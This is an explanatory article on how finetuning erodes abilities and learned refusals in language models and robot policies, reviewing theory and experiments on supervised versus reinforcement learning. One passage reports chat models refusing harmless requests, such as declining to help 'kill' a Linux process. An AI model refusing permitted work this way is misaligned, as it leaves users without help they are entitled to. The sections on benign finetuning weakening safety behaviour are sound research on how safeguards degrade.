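# How finetuning erodes abilities and safety behaviour in language models, and what robot policies show about the same process

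## What finetuning does to a model, and how losses are measured

Finetuning means training an existing machine-learning model further on a narrower set of data. A hospital may finetune a general-purpose language model on clinical notes, and a robotics laboratory may finetune one on recordings of a robot arm at work. The model usually improves at the new task but tends to get worse at some things it could do before. Researchers call any such measured drop forgetting, whatever the cause. Safety behaviour, such as refusing to explain how to build a weapon, can weaken in the same way, even when the new data contain nothing harmful and nobody meant to weaken it.

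In 1989 Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen observed this effect in a small neural network. They trained it on 17 sums involving the number one, then on 17 sums involving the number two. Its score on the first set fell from 100% to 20% within five rounds of the new training and to zero by the fifteenth, as French recounts in *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (1999). They named this catastrophic interference, and suspected that it happened because the network stored everything it had learned in a single set of connection strengths.

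### The stages of training

A language model is a neural network that reads text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Its behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. In pretraining, the developer runs a very large body of text through the network and repeatedly adjusts the weights to make the token that actually came next more probable. This produces a base model, which continues text well but is poor at answering questions. In an example from Lambert's (2025) textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Meta's base model Llama 3.1 405B is given the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Its output names George W. Bush, then continues with text about the governor of Florida, an internet gambling law and the Gregorian calendar. Tülu 3 405B, a finetuned model, answers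 the same prompt in two sentences.

Most of that difference starts with supervised finetuning. The developer collects prompts $x$ with a good answer $y$ to each, and trains the model to make those answers more probable. The loss, the quantity that training pushes down, is

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{(x,y)} \sum_{t=1}^{|y|} \log P_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where $\theta$ stands for the weights, $y_t$ for the token at position $t$ of the supplied answer, and $y_{<t}$ for the part of the answer before it. If the model already gives each token of the answer a probability close to 1, the loss is close to zero. Pretraining uses the same loss on every token; in supervised finetuning developers normally leave the prompt tokens out of the sum, so that the model learns to write answers and does not learn to write questions. Nothing outside the dataset appears in the formula. An adjustment that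 makes the supplied answers slightly likelier and ruins the model's French counts as pure improvement, so long as the data contain no French.

Preference finetuning uses judgements of which of two answers is better. In the older form, the developer first trains a separate reward model to predict those judgements as a score, and then applies reinforcement learning: the model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes the kind that scored well more likely. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model and adjusts the weights directly from the judged pairs. A newer stage is reinforcement learning on checkable rewards, where a program scores answers, for example by comparing the answer to a maths problem with the known result or by running code against tests. In most reinforcement learning the model trains on text it has just produced, which is called on-policy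 training. In supervised finetuning, the answers come from a fixed dataset and may be very different from what the model would have written.

The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory, has published the whole sequence for one family of models. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, describe pretraining on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, two much shorter stages on selected text, and then supervised finetuning, DPO and reinforcement learning on checkable rewards, in that order. The later datasets are tiny by comparison. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), a study that reran the supervised and preference stages on its own models, used 2.1 million examples for the first and 150,000 pairs of answers for the second. Calendar time was lopsided too: of the roughly 56 days it took to train the larger Olmo 3 reasoning model, pretraining and its follow-up stages used about 47 and all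 the finetuning about nine, repeated runs included. (The balance is moving. The team later continued the reinforcement learning for another three weeks to get a better model.)

A company that downloads such a model and trains it on its own documents adds another stage to the chain. Each stage has a starting model, which is the model just before that round of training. Forgetting is always a loss relative to some starting model.

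### Safety behaviour is a product of finetuning

A base model does not consistently refuse harmful requests. It learns to do so during finetuning, from example answers that decline such requests and from preference judgements that rank a refusal above compliance. According to Lambert, making models harmless as well as helpful was one of the early popular uses of training on human feedback.

Models can also learn to refuse harmless requests. In 2023, several chat models did so because of single words. Lambert reproduces one reply to a user who wanted to "kill" a Linux process, in which the model declined to help harm Linux processes "or any other living being". He attributes such failures to how developers balanced their training data and to deployment settings, such as the hidden instructions a chatbot receives before a conversation. He says the accepted fix is to change the training data.

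Refusal is stored in the same weights as arithmetic and French, and the model learned it through the same kind of training. If a later dataset contains no harmful requests, the supervised loss has no term that rewards refusing them, so later finetuning can disturb refusal as it disturbs any other ability. Only experiments can show whether it does, and how badly. Lambert also reports that heavily finetuned models can be hard to change, even when they refuse too much, and that evidence alone would suggest that safety habits are fairly sturdy. Many chat applications also run separate filters on the user's request and the model's reply, so a product may keep some protection that finetuning cannot affect.

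### Low-rank updates and KL divergence

Full finetuning adjusts every weight, which is expensive for a large model. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed a cheaper method that is now very common. LoRA stands for low-rank adaptation. The weights of a network sit in large tables, or matrices. LoRA leaves each original matrix $W_0$ frozen and trains a correction to it:

$$W = W_0 + BA$$

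If $W_0$ has $d$ rows and $k$ columns, then $B$ has $d$ rows and $r$ columns, and $A$ has $r$ rows and $k$ columns, where $r$ (the rank) is far smaller than $d$ or $k$. Training starts with $B$ at zero, so the model is initially identical to the starting model. On GPT-3, a language model, this method cut the number of trainable weights from 175,255.8 million to 4.7 million. Accuracy at turning questions into database queries was similar, at 73.4% against 73.8% for full finetuning, with a fluctuation of about half a point either way.

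Although the LoRA correction is small, it can affect the rest of the model, because the product $BA$ has an entry for every entry of $W_0$ and can alter all of them. Anyone who has kept $A$ and $B$ can restore the starting model by subtracting $BA$.

Researchers mostly use the KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence to measure how far finetuning has moved a model's behaviour, as opposed to its weights. For a given prompt, it is the average logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities that the starting model and the finetuned model give to each possible output. It is zero when the two models' probabilities are identical. The result depends on which model's outputs are averaged over. If they are the finetuned model's, the divergence is large when that model gives high probability to outputs that were very unlikely under the starting model. Averaging over the starting model's outputs instead gives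 a large value when finetuning has made previously likely outputs very unlikely.

Suppose the starting model refuses a certain request 90% of the time and complies 10% of the time, and the finetuned model does each half the time. The KL divergence is then about 0.51 when averaged over the finetuned model's responses and 0.37 when averaged over the starting model's. Because the two directions can give different values, KL divergence is not strictly a distance, though people in the field often call it one. In reinforcement learning, developers commonly subtract a multiple of the first version from the reward to keep the model near its starting point. Supervised finetuning and reinforcement learning correspond to opposite directions, and some theories of forgetting are based on this difference.

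### Robot policies with a language model inside

A robot policy is the program that decides, from what a robot senses, what it does next. Many recent ones are vision-language-action models, which Li, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Language-Action Safety*, break down into three parts:

- The **vision encoder** turns each camera image into a series of vectors, one for each patch of the picture. Developers usually take an encoder that has already learned to match images with captions, and freeze it or train it only lightly.
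- The **language backbone** is a large language model, often an openly available one such as Meta's LLaMA. It receives the image vectors together with an instruction like "pick up the red block and place it in the bowl".
- The **action decoder** converts the backbone's output into movement commands. Some decoders divide each movement into small steps and treat every step as a token, so that the model writes out actions as it would write words. Others attach a small additional network that produces the numbers directly, or that shapes random noise into a movement (flow matching).

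Robot policies are also trained in stages. The encoder and the backbone first learn from web text and captioned images, which makes them a vision-language model that can discuss a picture. The model is then finetuned on demonstrations, many recorded while a person steered the robot. Open X-Embodiment, a widely used collection, holds about a million demonstrations from 22 kinds of robot. The usual objective, behaviour cloning, raises the probability of the demonstrated action given the images and the instruction. This is the supervised loss again, with actions in place of answer tokens. The match is exact when the decoder writes actions as tokens, and looser when a new network produces continuous movements.

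Robot policies are worth comparing with chatbots because their backbone has the same architecture and pretraining. The backbone gives the robot factual knowledge, common sense and the ability to follow instructions. Li and colleagues point out that it also brings the weaknesses of language models, including vulnerability to jailbreaks, which are prompts built to get round a refusal. Teaching the backbone to act is a severe case of finetuning, because the starting model produced sentences and the new data may train it to output only arm movements. The comparison is more limited for safety behaviour, since some backbones have had no safety training and so have no learned refusals to lose.

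### Measuring a loss

Researchers measure losses by comparing a model's results on the same test before and after finetuning. For abilities, the test is a benchmark, a fixed set of questions or problems with a marking scheme. MMLU, for example, has multiple-choice questions on a wide range of subjects. For safety, the test is a list of harmful requests, and the harmful compliance rate is the share that the model answers instead of refusing. Many papers call this the attack success rate, even when no one is attacking the model. Researchers also need to count how many harmless requests the model refuses, because a model that refused everything would get a perfect safety score. For robots, the usual measure is task success, the share of trials in which the robot finishes the job. Task success doesn't identify the cause of a failure. If the gripper closes on the wrong block, the error could be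 in seeing, in understanding the instruction or in moving.

Some apparent losses are noise. Lambert reports that in the Olmo 3 project, repeated runs of the same test on the same model had a standard deviation of 1.48 points on GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, and 0.22 on MMLU. A one-point drop could therefore easily be noise on GPQA but is unlikely to be on MMLU. Retraining with a different random seed adds further variation. Lambert also notes that when something in a training run is badly broken, scores can fall by 10 to 20 points even on the tests that usually vary little.

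Most developers release only the final model. When a developer also releases the model from the end of each training stage, researchers can attribute a change to one kind of training. *Represented but misread* (2026) does this with Olmo 2, Olmo 3 and Apertus 1.5.

Interpreting a genuine drop in a score is harder. Suppose a model used to answer a multiple-choice question correctly with the letter C. After finetuning on conversational prose, it writes out the name of the correct theorem instead, and the marking program, which looks for a letter, marks it wrong. The knowledge is intact, but the answer format has changed. According to Lambert, a formatting mismatch can lower a score from 60% to nearly zero. Checking which option the model gives the highest probability, instead of marking its written answer, partly solves this problem. A model may also learn from its new data to be brief, stop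 writing out its working, and get long calculations wrong. This is a change of habit, and asking for the working may restore the old score. Lost knowledge becomes the likely explanation only when the model fails under the most favourable prompting.

*CapTrack* (Thede, Winzeck and colleagues, 2026) is a set of tests built around this problem. It separates what a model can do if prompted ideally, what it will do by default (including whether it refuses) and how reliably it carries out instructions about format, tools and sources. Every result is a percentage change from the starting model, so a fall from 50 points to 45 counts as a 10% loss. When an 80-billion-weight model from the Qwen 3 family was finetuned on legal data, its score rose by 0.4% on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and by 0.7% on a test of instruction following. But it fell by 16.4% on the tests in other languages, a loss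 that the first two tests alone would have missed. Changes in default behaviour need more careful interpretation, and Thede and colleagues accept that some are trade-offs that suit the application, such as shorter answers, which a law firm may want.

Losses can also be measured by how quickly a network relearns old material. After McCloskey and Cohen's experiment, Hetherington and Seidenberg retrained networks on the original material and timed their recovery. Networks that had apparently forgotten everything often relearned it very quickly, so much of it must have survived in the weights. French adds that later work found not all catastrophic forgetting is so easily reversed.

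## Theory: why training on one task should disturb others

McCloskey and Cohen suspected that interference arises because a network stores everything in one set of connections. That would explain why new training can damage old abilities, but it doesn't predict how much damage there will be or explain why some training methods cause more than others. Some later theories are about which weight changes harm old tasks, while others concern how far the model's probabilities move. These theories give exact results for simple models, but real language models violate at least one assumption behind each.

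### The curvature estimate

Let $\theta_0$ be the weights of the starting model, $D$ the change that finetuning makes to them, and $L_{\text{old}}$ the average loss on the old tasks. If $D$ is small, a Taylor expansion gives

$$L_{\text{old}}(\theta_0 + D) \approx L_{\text{old}}(\theta_0) + g^\top D + \tfrac{1}{2} D^\top H D$$

where $g$ is the slope of the old loss at the starting point and $H$ is its curvature, the matrix of second derivatives. If the starting model sits at a minimum of the old loss, the slope is zero and the middle term disappears. If the model's probabilities on old prompts also match the old data exactly, then $H$ equals the Fisher information matrix

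$$F = \mathbb{E}\left[\nabla \log P_{\theta_0}(y \mid x)\, \nabla \log P_{\theta_0}(y \mid x)^\top\right]$$

averaged over old prompts $x$ and the model's own answers $y$. The damage is then about $\tfrac{1}{2} D^\top F D$.

The matrix $F$ measures how strongly a small change in the weights would alter the answers to old prompts. Suppose one weight has a curvature of 100 and another 0.01, with no interaction between them. Moving the first by 0.1 adds 0.5 to the old loss, while moving the second by the same amount adds 0.00005. Doubling the whole update quadruples the increase in the old loss. The loss on the new task does not include $F$, so nothing in supervised finetuning keeps $D$ away from the directions of high curvature.

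*The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (Springer, Lee and colleagues, 2026) derives the same formula for safety behaviour. It scores a safety skill by the average log-probability the model gives ideal responses, and assumes that the starting model reproduces the ideal distribution exactly. The loss of skill then equals the KL divergence between the starting and finetuned models on safety prompts, averaged over the starting model's answers. For small changes, that divergence is $\tfrac{1}{2} D^\top F D$.

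No released language model meets these conditions exactly. Developers stop pretraining before the loss on every subject has reached its minimum, and they balance refusal training against helpfulness. The slope term is therefore not zero, and for a small enough update it outweighs the quadratic term. It can have either sign, so new training may improve an old skill. The expansion also holds only near the starting point, because $F$ changes as the weights move. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) tested how well a Fisher-weighted measure of weight change predicted forgetting in a small image classifier. It explained 58% of the variation, no more than a plain measure of the size of the change, whereas the KL divergence between the model's outputs before and after training explained 96%. The curvature estimate is still a useful approximation, and elastic weight consolidation, an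 early remedy for forgetting, adds a version of it to the training loss as a penalty.

By this estimate, a random update would do almost no harm. Springer and colleagues prove that an update of length $\eta$ in a random direction raises the loss, on average, by $\eta^2/2n$ times the sum of the curvatures, where $n$ is the number of weights. In a model with 3 billion weights of which 1,000 directions matter to some skill, a random update puts about one three-millionth of its squared length into those directions. If finetuning regularly does damage, its updates can't be random with respect to $F$. They would overlap with the directions that matter to an old skill if the new task relied on the same internal features, since the gradients of both tasks would then fall on the same weights.

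### Reweighting old answers or imitating new ones

Many tasks have more than one correct answer, and training methods differ in which one they favour. Supervised finetuning moves the model towards the answers in its dataset, however unlikely the model was to write them. On-policy reinforcement learning can only reward answers that the model produces, so it will almost never reinforce an answer with a probability of one in a million.

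Take a prompt to which the starting model gives one correct answer with probability 0.4, a second correct answer with probability 0.1, and wrong answers the remaining 0.5. There are many ways to become perfectly accurate:

| Model | Common correct answer | Rarer correct answer | Wrong answers | KL(new‖starting), in nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Renormalised | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.69 |
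| Common answer only | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.92 |
| Rarer answer only | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2.30 |

KL(new‖starting) averages over the outputs of the finetuned ("new") model and is measured here in nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms. For the renormalised model it is $0.8 \ln(0.8/0.4) + 0.2 \ln(0.2/0.1) = \ln 2$, or 0.69. For the model that gives only the rarer answer it is $\ln(1/0.1)$, or 2.30. A supervised dataset whose author favoured the rarer answer would push the model to the last row, further from the starting model than the renormalised model is, but no more accurate.

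No perfectly accurate model can have a divergence from the starting model below 0.69. Shenfeld and colleagues show that this divergence equals the model's divergence from the renormalised model plus $-\ln 0.5 \approx 0.69$. The second term depends only on how often the starting model was right, and the first is zero only for the renormalised model itself.

Averaging over the starting model's outputs instead makes KL(starting‖new) infinite for all three accurate models in the table. Half of those outputs are wrong answers, to which the accurate models give probability zero, so the sum contains $0.5 \ln(0.5/0)$. A real network never gives an answer a probability of exactly zero, so measured values are finite, but they depend heavily on how close to zero the probability of a wrong answer gets. If the renormalised model still gave wrong answers 1% of the time, KL(starting‖new) would be 1.61.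 At 0.1% it would be 2.76, even though the balance between the two correct answers had not changed.

Shenfeld and colleagues use both directions of KL divergence. Their theorem concerns KL(new‖starting), but the quantity they found to track forgetting in experiments is KL(starting‖new), measured on prompts from the new task. They also built an ideal set of supervised labels by minimising KL(starting‖new) among perfectly accurate distributions. Strictly, this quantity is infinite for all of those distributions whenever the starting model can err. But the terms for wrong answers are the same for every candidate, and dropping them again gives the 0.8 and 0.2 split. Both directions therefore give the same closest accurate model here, though they may differ when a network can't represent every distribution.

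According to the theorem, policy gradient (the basic method of reinforcement learning) ends, under certain conditions, at the accurate model with the smallest KL(new‖starting). The proof treats training as two alternating steps. The first discards the wrong answers from the model's current distribution and renormalises the rest. The second finds the model closest to the result that the network can represent. Repeating these steps leads to the nearest accurate model if the representable models form an exponential family, a mathematically convenient class, and the errors in the second step have a finite sum.

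Shenfeld and colleagues acknowledge that neural networks do not in general form such a family. The conditions also require every model in the family to give every answer some probability, which rules out perfect accuracy, so the result can hold only as a limit. Ordinary policy gradient also takes small steps and never completes the second operation. For a model with one adjustable score per answer, the exact gradient raises the score of each correct answer in proportion to its current probability. In the example, the common answer's score rises four times as fast as the rarer one's. The ratio of their probabilities therefore grows beyond 4 to 1, and the model drifts towards giving only the common answer, which puts it 0.92 nats from the starting model, still much closer than 2.30. There is thus good reason to expect training to favour answers the model already gives, but not to claim that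 it finds the nearest solution.

### How a shift on new prompts could harm old ones

None of this explains why a large shift on chemistry questions should damage a model's knowledge of history, and Shenfeld and colleagues say they have no mechanism. Liang, Jin and colleagues (2026) work one out for a very small model in *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics*. A prompt is a list of numbers, and the model gives each possible answer a score that is linear in those numbers, then picks the highest. The answers belong to two classes, say "yes" and "no", with several wordings of each. A teacher supplies the demonstrations, and its answers are always in the correct class. All tasks share the same rule for which class is correct, but they differ in where their prompts cluster and in which wordings the teacher tends to use.

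Suppose that the teacher on a new task almost always uses the same wording for "yes" but varies its wording for "no". Supervised finetuning teaches the model this preference by raising the score of the favoured "yes". Because scores are linear, the score also rises on any old prompt that lies in the same direction as the new prompts. On some of those old prompts the right answer is "no", but the favoured "yes" now scores higher than every wording of "no", so learning the teacher's style has caused the model to make a factual error. Reinforcement learning that rewards correctness gives every correct wording the same reward, so a model that starts with no preference among wordings doesn't develop one.

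Liang and colleagues prove that supervised training causes errors on both the old and the new task during an initial period, while reinforcement learning with exact gradients causes none. They assume that the starting model is perfect on the old task and has no preferred wordings, that the new prompts are off-centre, and that the teacher's preference is stronger in one class than in the other. In simulations under idealised training, the gap disappeared when they removed either the off-centre prompts or the teacher's preferences. The gap is also temporary, because the supervised model's errors on both tasks fall back to zero with small steps and enough further training. Unlike the model in the theorem, real models start with strong preferences among wordings, and the exact gradient widens them, as it widened the 4 to 1 ratio above.

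Uemura and Suzuki (2026), in *Learning without Overwriting*, reach a related result for multi-step reasoning, which they represent as a walk through a graph of reasoning states. They compare supervised training on complete correct paths with self-distillation, in which the model writes its own path and learns to match the predictions it would make if given a hint. The hint covers only the few difficult steps, so self-distillation changes the model only there. Supervised training changes it at every step along the path, and can overwrite routine steps that earlier tasks need. However, Uemura and Suzuki assume that tasks conflict only over routine steps, and that the starting model already handles those steps well. Both assumptions favour self-distillation, because it leaves routine steps alone.

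Recent experiments suggest that neither distance nor on-policy data fully explains forgetting. *Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens* (2026), a small study, compares a supervised run and an on-policy run whose outputs moved almost exactly the same distance, 0.01093 and 0.01092 on a measure other than KL. On a scale where 1 means no loss of earlier abilities, the supervised run scored 0.83 and the on-policy run 0.95. This counts against any simple law based on distance, but it fits the idea that training on the model's own outputs causes less forgetting. *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* (2026) casts doubt on that idea too. It trained weaker models to imitate stronger ones, and independently varied the source of the training text, the direction of KL and the learning rate (the size of each training step). Forgetting depended mainly on the learning rate, and the source of the text mattered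 less. Many earlier comparisons of supervised and reinforcement learning had changed several of these factors at once.

### The Gaussian analysis

Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026), in *Retaining by Doing*, began with a puzzle about the two directions of KL. They compare the model being trained with an optimal model, the ideal result of training, and not with the starting model. Supervised finetuning on ideal answers minimises KL(optimal‖new). Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty minimises KL(new‖optimal), where the optimal model for a prompt $x$ is

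$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

with $\pi_0$ the starting model, $r$ the reward and $\beta$ the strength of the penalty.

In Chen and colleagues' experiments on language models, reinforcement learning caused less forgetting than supervised training, contrary to the usual intuition. Supervised training minimises KL(optimal‖new), which should make the trained model cover every kind of good answer, whereas reinforcement learning minimises KL(new‖optimal), which a model can keep fairly low by giving only one kind.

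To see how this could happen, they replaced the language model with Gaussian distributions (bell curves) on a line. The target has an "old" peak at −3 with 75% of the probability, which represents prior knowledge, and a "new" peak at 3.5 with 25%, which represents the new task. Supervised training uses samples from the new peak, and on-policy training uses samples from the model itself. They trained until the model's overlap with the new peak had risen by 0.9, on a scale from 0 to 1, then measured how much overlap with the old peak it had lost.

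When the starting model was a single bell curve near the old peak, the intuition held. The curve could reach the new peak only by stretching or moving, and it lost 0.64 of its old overlap under supervised training and 0.70 under on-policy training. The result reversed when the starting model had two curves, a large one near the old peak and a smaller one at 0.5. On-policy training moved the small curve to the new peak and left the large one mostly intact. Supervised training stretched the small curve and then moved probability out of the large one, losing 0.12 of the old overlap.

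Chen and colleagues consider the two-curve case closer to a real language model, which can already produce many kinds of answer. That is plausible, but the simulation can't test it. The result also depends on the settings. Supervised training failed to learn the task at the on-policy run's learning rate, and needed a rate 15 times as high (0.15) to reach the new peak. When the distance between the small curve and the new peak was increased from 3 to between 4 and 6, on-policy training began to cause forgetting too.

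Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training*, turned the two-peak picture into theorems. Let $w$ be the share of probability that the model gives to the old peak. If the peaks do not overlap, the supervised loss on new data contains the term

$$\ln \frac{1}{1-w}$$

which is 1.39 at $w = 0.75$ and reaches zero only at $w = 0$. The best solution is to abandon the old peak completely, even if the model describes it perfectly. For reinforcement learning they use a target that gives the old peak a share $\alpha$. The corresponding term is

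$$w \ln \frac{w}{\alpha} + (1-w) \ln \frac{1-w}{1-\alpha}$$

and its minimum is at $w = \alpha$, so the old behaviour survives. They prove similar results for overlapping Gaussians, where on-policy training disturbs a correct old peak by an amount that shrinks exponentially as the peaks move apart.

Liang and colleagues point out that the two objectives have different targets. The supervised target contains only new data, whereas the reinforcement learning target already includes the old behaviour. If it contained only the new data, KL(new‖target) would be infinite for any model that kept some probability on a separate old peak, so reinforcement learning would have to abandon that peak too. The theorem shows that old behaviour survives when the target includes it. In reinforcement learning, the KL penalty adds the old behaviour to the target. But Chen and colleagues found that removing the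 penalty made little difference in most of their experiments, and Shenfeld and colleagues trained their language models without one, so the penalty can't be the main reason that reinforcement learning preserved more.

Another problem with the Gaussian picture is that its old and new peaks share a total probability of one, while a language model has a separate distribution for every prompt. Learning new answers to chemistry questions therefore takes no probability away from the model's answers about history. The two can interfere only through shared weights, which the Gaussian picture leaves out.

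All four of the main papers here rely on KL divergence, but they apply it to different pairs of distributions:

| Source | Quantity | What it describes |
|---|---|---|
| Shenfeld and colleagues, theorem | KL(new‖starting) | Where policy gradient ends up |
| Shenfeld and colleagues, experiments | KL(starting‖new) on new-task prompts | How much forgetting to expect |
| Chen and colleagues | KL(optimal‖new) and KL(new‖optimal) | Supervised and reinforcement learning |
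| Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan | KL(new data‖new) and KL(new‖old–new mixture) | Supervised and reinforcement learning |
| Springer and colleagues | KL(starting‖new) on safety prompts | Loss of safety behaviour |

Chen and colleagues also tested the measure from Shenfeld's experiments on their own models, and found a correlation of only 0.52 with forgetting.

### Updates that bend towards safety-critical directions

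Springer and colleagues use the curvature estimate to explain why harmless data can weaken refusals. Earlier studies suggest that safety behaviour depends on a small set of directions in weight space. An update learned from maths problems should be almost at right angles to these directions, for the same reason that random updates are harmless. Springer and colleagues argue that an update can start at right angles to the sensitive directions and still bend towards them during training.

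Consider a model with two weights, both starting at zero: $a$, which helps with the new task, and $s$, on which safety depends. Suppose the finetuning loss is $-a - c\,a s$, where $c$ is a constant. At the start, only a change in $a$ reduces the loss, so training does not change $s$. Once $a$ has grown, increasing $s$ also reduces the loss. After a short training time $t$, $a$ is about $t$ and $s$ is about $ct^2/2$. If safety has curvature $\lambda$ in the direction of $s$, the damage is $\tfrac{1}{2}\lambda s^2$, or about $\lambda c^2 t^4/8$. Doubling the training time multiplies the damage by 16, so safety can change little for a long time and then appear to collapse suddenly.

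The general version has three conditions:

- **Low-rank sensitivity**: nearly all the curvature of the safety skill lies in a few directions.
- **Initial orthogonality**: the first finetuning gradient has almost no component in those directions.
- **Curvature coupling**: the finetuning gradient turns towards them as the weights move, at a rate of at least $\gamma$.

Given these conditions, they prove that movement into the sensitive directions, weighted by curvature, is at least $\gamma t^2/2$, minus a term for any initial overlap and an error of order $t^3$. This part is sound for short training times if the initial overlap is small enough. They then combine this bound with the curvature estimate to conclude that safety damage grows at least as fast as $t^4$.

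That last step has a gap. The proof subtracts the curvature estimate's error term, which is of order $t^3$ along the path of training, from a gain of order $t^4$. Early in training $t$ is small, so the error term can exceed the gain. At $t = 0.01$, for example, $t^3$ is a hundred times $t^4$. The lower bound can then be negative, in which case it doesn't rule out zero damage. The two-weight example avoids the problem only because its safety damage is exactly quadratic, with no error term. A general proof would need a further assumption about the directions that are supposed to be safe.

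Springer and colleagues measured the curvature of safety behaviour in two small models and found it concentrated in a few directions, as the theorem assumes. They did not measure curvature coupling, the condition the theorem depends on most, because they say it would take too much computation. Instead, they calculated how far each completed update overlapped with the sensitive directions. This tests the original estimate $\tfrac{1}{2} D^\top F D$, but it can't show whether an update began at right angles to those directions and later bent towards them. Under full finetuning, the overlap separated most of the damaging datasets from the harmless ones, but with LoRA there was no clear relationship between overlap and damage.

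They call the loss of safety "structurally inevitable" under their conditions, but it did not occur in all their experiments. A small Llama model scored 1.11 for harmfulness on a five-point scale before LoRA finetuning and 1.10 after it, whether the training data was dialogue summaries or school maths. Finetuning on the same maths data raised a small Qwen model's score from 1.24 to 3.63. Under the theory, this difference would have to come from stronger coupling in the Qwen model, but that is a guess without a measurement of coupling.

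Springer and colleagues also conclude that defences which keep updates at right angles to the sensitive directions must fail, but the theorem covers ordinary gradient descent without such a defence. If a developer removed the $s$ component from every update in the two-weight example, $s$ would stay at zero however strong the coupling. The defence can still fail if the sensitive directions change during training and the developer keeps guarding the old ones. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) provides some evidence that they do change. It measured the Fisher matrix for safety behaviour and found that, after safety training had flattened its curvature, benign finetuning concentrated it again in late layers. A defence based on the starting model's $F$ would become less accurate as that happened.

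## Controlled experiments on general abilities

To find out what finetuning damages, researchers train copies of one model in different ways and test each copy on abilities the new data did not cover. Shenfeld and colleagues did this with Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct, a chat model with 3 billion weights. They trained copies on maths problems, chemistry questions or tool use (writing correct requests to outside software). For each task, they trained some copies with supervised finetuning and others with reinforcement learning on the same prompts, rewarding only success.

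Stronger models wrote the supervised answers for two of the tasks, GPT-4o for chemistry and DeepSeek R1 for maths. Shenfeld and colleagues sampled R1 up to 16 times per maths problem and kept one answer that reached the right result, which they found for 96% of the problems. They measured forgetting on six unrelated benchmarks, including MMLU for general knowledge, IFEval for following precise instructions and HumanEval for programming.

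A run that learns more of the new task often also forgets more, so the researchers trained dozens of copies with different learning rates, batch sizes and numbers of passes through the data, instead of comparing a single run of each method. They selected the copies within two points of the best trade-off between new and old abilities, and fitted a curve for each method. At equal accuracy on the new task, the reinforcement learning copies had lost almost nothing on the old benchmarks, while the supervised copies had lost a lot. The gap was widest in maths, where even small gains from supervised training came with a sharp fall in earlier abilities. In chemistry and tool use, the supervised copies kept some earlier ability at first but lost it quickly as they approached high accuracy on the new task.

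Shenfeld and colleagues repeated the comparison on a simulated robot arm controlled by OpenVLA, a vision-language-action model with 7 billion weights. The new task was to pick up a can, and the test of forgetting was opening and closing drawers. They varied the can's position over a 10 by 10 grid. For supervised training, an older robot policy called RT-1 supplied ten successful demonstrations per position. In reinforcement learning, OpenVLA made five attempts per position in each round and earned a reward only for success. As in the language experiments, supervised training improved performance on the new task but worsened it on the old one, while reinforcement learning largely preserved the old skill. The experiment covered only one new task and one kind of old task. Because OpenVLA was already a robot policy when the finetuning began, the results show one movement skill displacing another,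 but not what the language backbone lost when it first learned to act.

### The digit experiment

Running reinforcement learning on a language model to completion hundreds of times is too expensive, so Shenfeld and colleagues built a miniature version of the experiment. A three-layer network receives an image of a handwritten digit and must output any digit of the same parity. For a 4, the correct answers are 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8. They first trained the network on 500 digit images and 500 images of clothing, then finetuned it on digits alone and measured how much its clothing score fell. They used 15 learning rates and took measurements both during and at the end of training, which gave them about 500 results per method.

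One supervised dataset labelled every even digit 0 and every odd digit 1. A second used 0 or 4 for even digits and 1 or 5 for odd ones. These datasets gave different trade-offs between learning and forgetting. But when Shenfeld and colleagues plotted forgetting against KL(starting‖new), measured on the digit pictures, the supervised and reinforcement learning results all fell on one quadratic curve, which explained 96% of the variation. KL(new‖starting) explained 93%, so there is little evidence for preferring one direction over the other. Changes in the network's internal activations explained only 52% to 55%. In the language models, a quadratic fit to KL(starting‖new) explained 71%, and Shenfeld and colleagues attribute the remainder to noise in estimating both KL and accuracy.

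A correlation doesn't establish that distance causes forgetting, so two further experiments varied the labels used in supervised training. The first drew labels from the renormalised target, the perfectly accurate one closest to the starting network. Supervised training on these labels caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning did. In the second, supervised training on the answers of a network that had finished reinforcement learning reproduced the good trade-off of reinforcement learning. Both results suggest that forgetting depended on which correct answers the network had to imitate rather than on the supervised loss itself.

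For free text, nobody can list every correct answer and rescale its probability. The nearest equivalent is to sample answers from the starting model and keep the correct ones.

### Training on answers the model has just written

Chen and colleagues tried this as part of a wider comparison on four Llama and Qwen chat models with between 1 and 8 billion weights. The new tasks were following precise instructions (IFEval), general knowledge (MMLU) and Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target. They recorded the gain on the new task and the average drop across a set of competition maths problems, two safety tests and the other two new tasks.

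The ordinary supervised runs used correct answers written by Llama 3.3 70B, a much larger model. The reinforcement learning runs used GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a common method that scores several answers to the same prompt against one another. The results for the two larger models, in percentage points, were:

| Model and new task | Supervised gain | Supervised drop elsewhere | GRPO gain | GRPO drop elsewhere |
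|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, instructions | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, knowledge | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Countdown | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, instructions | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, knowledge | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, Countdown | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

A negative drop is a small improvement. On instruction following, the model learned more from supervised training than from GRPO, so the extra learning may explain some of the extra loss in general abilities. It can't explain the difference on Countdown, where the model learned far more from GRPO and lost no general ability.

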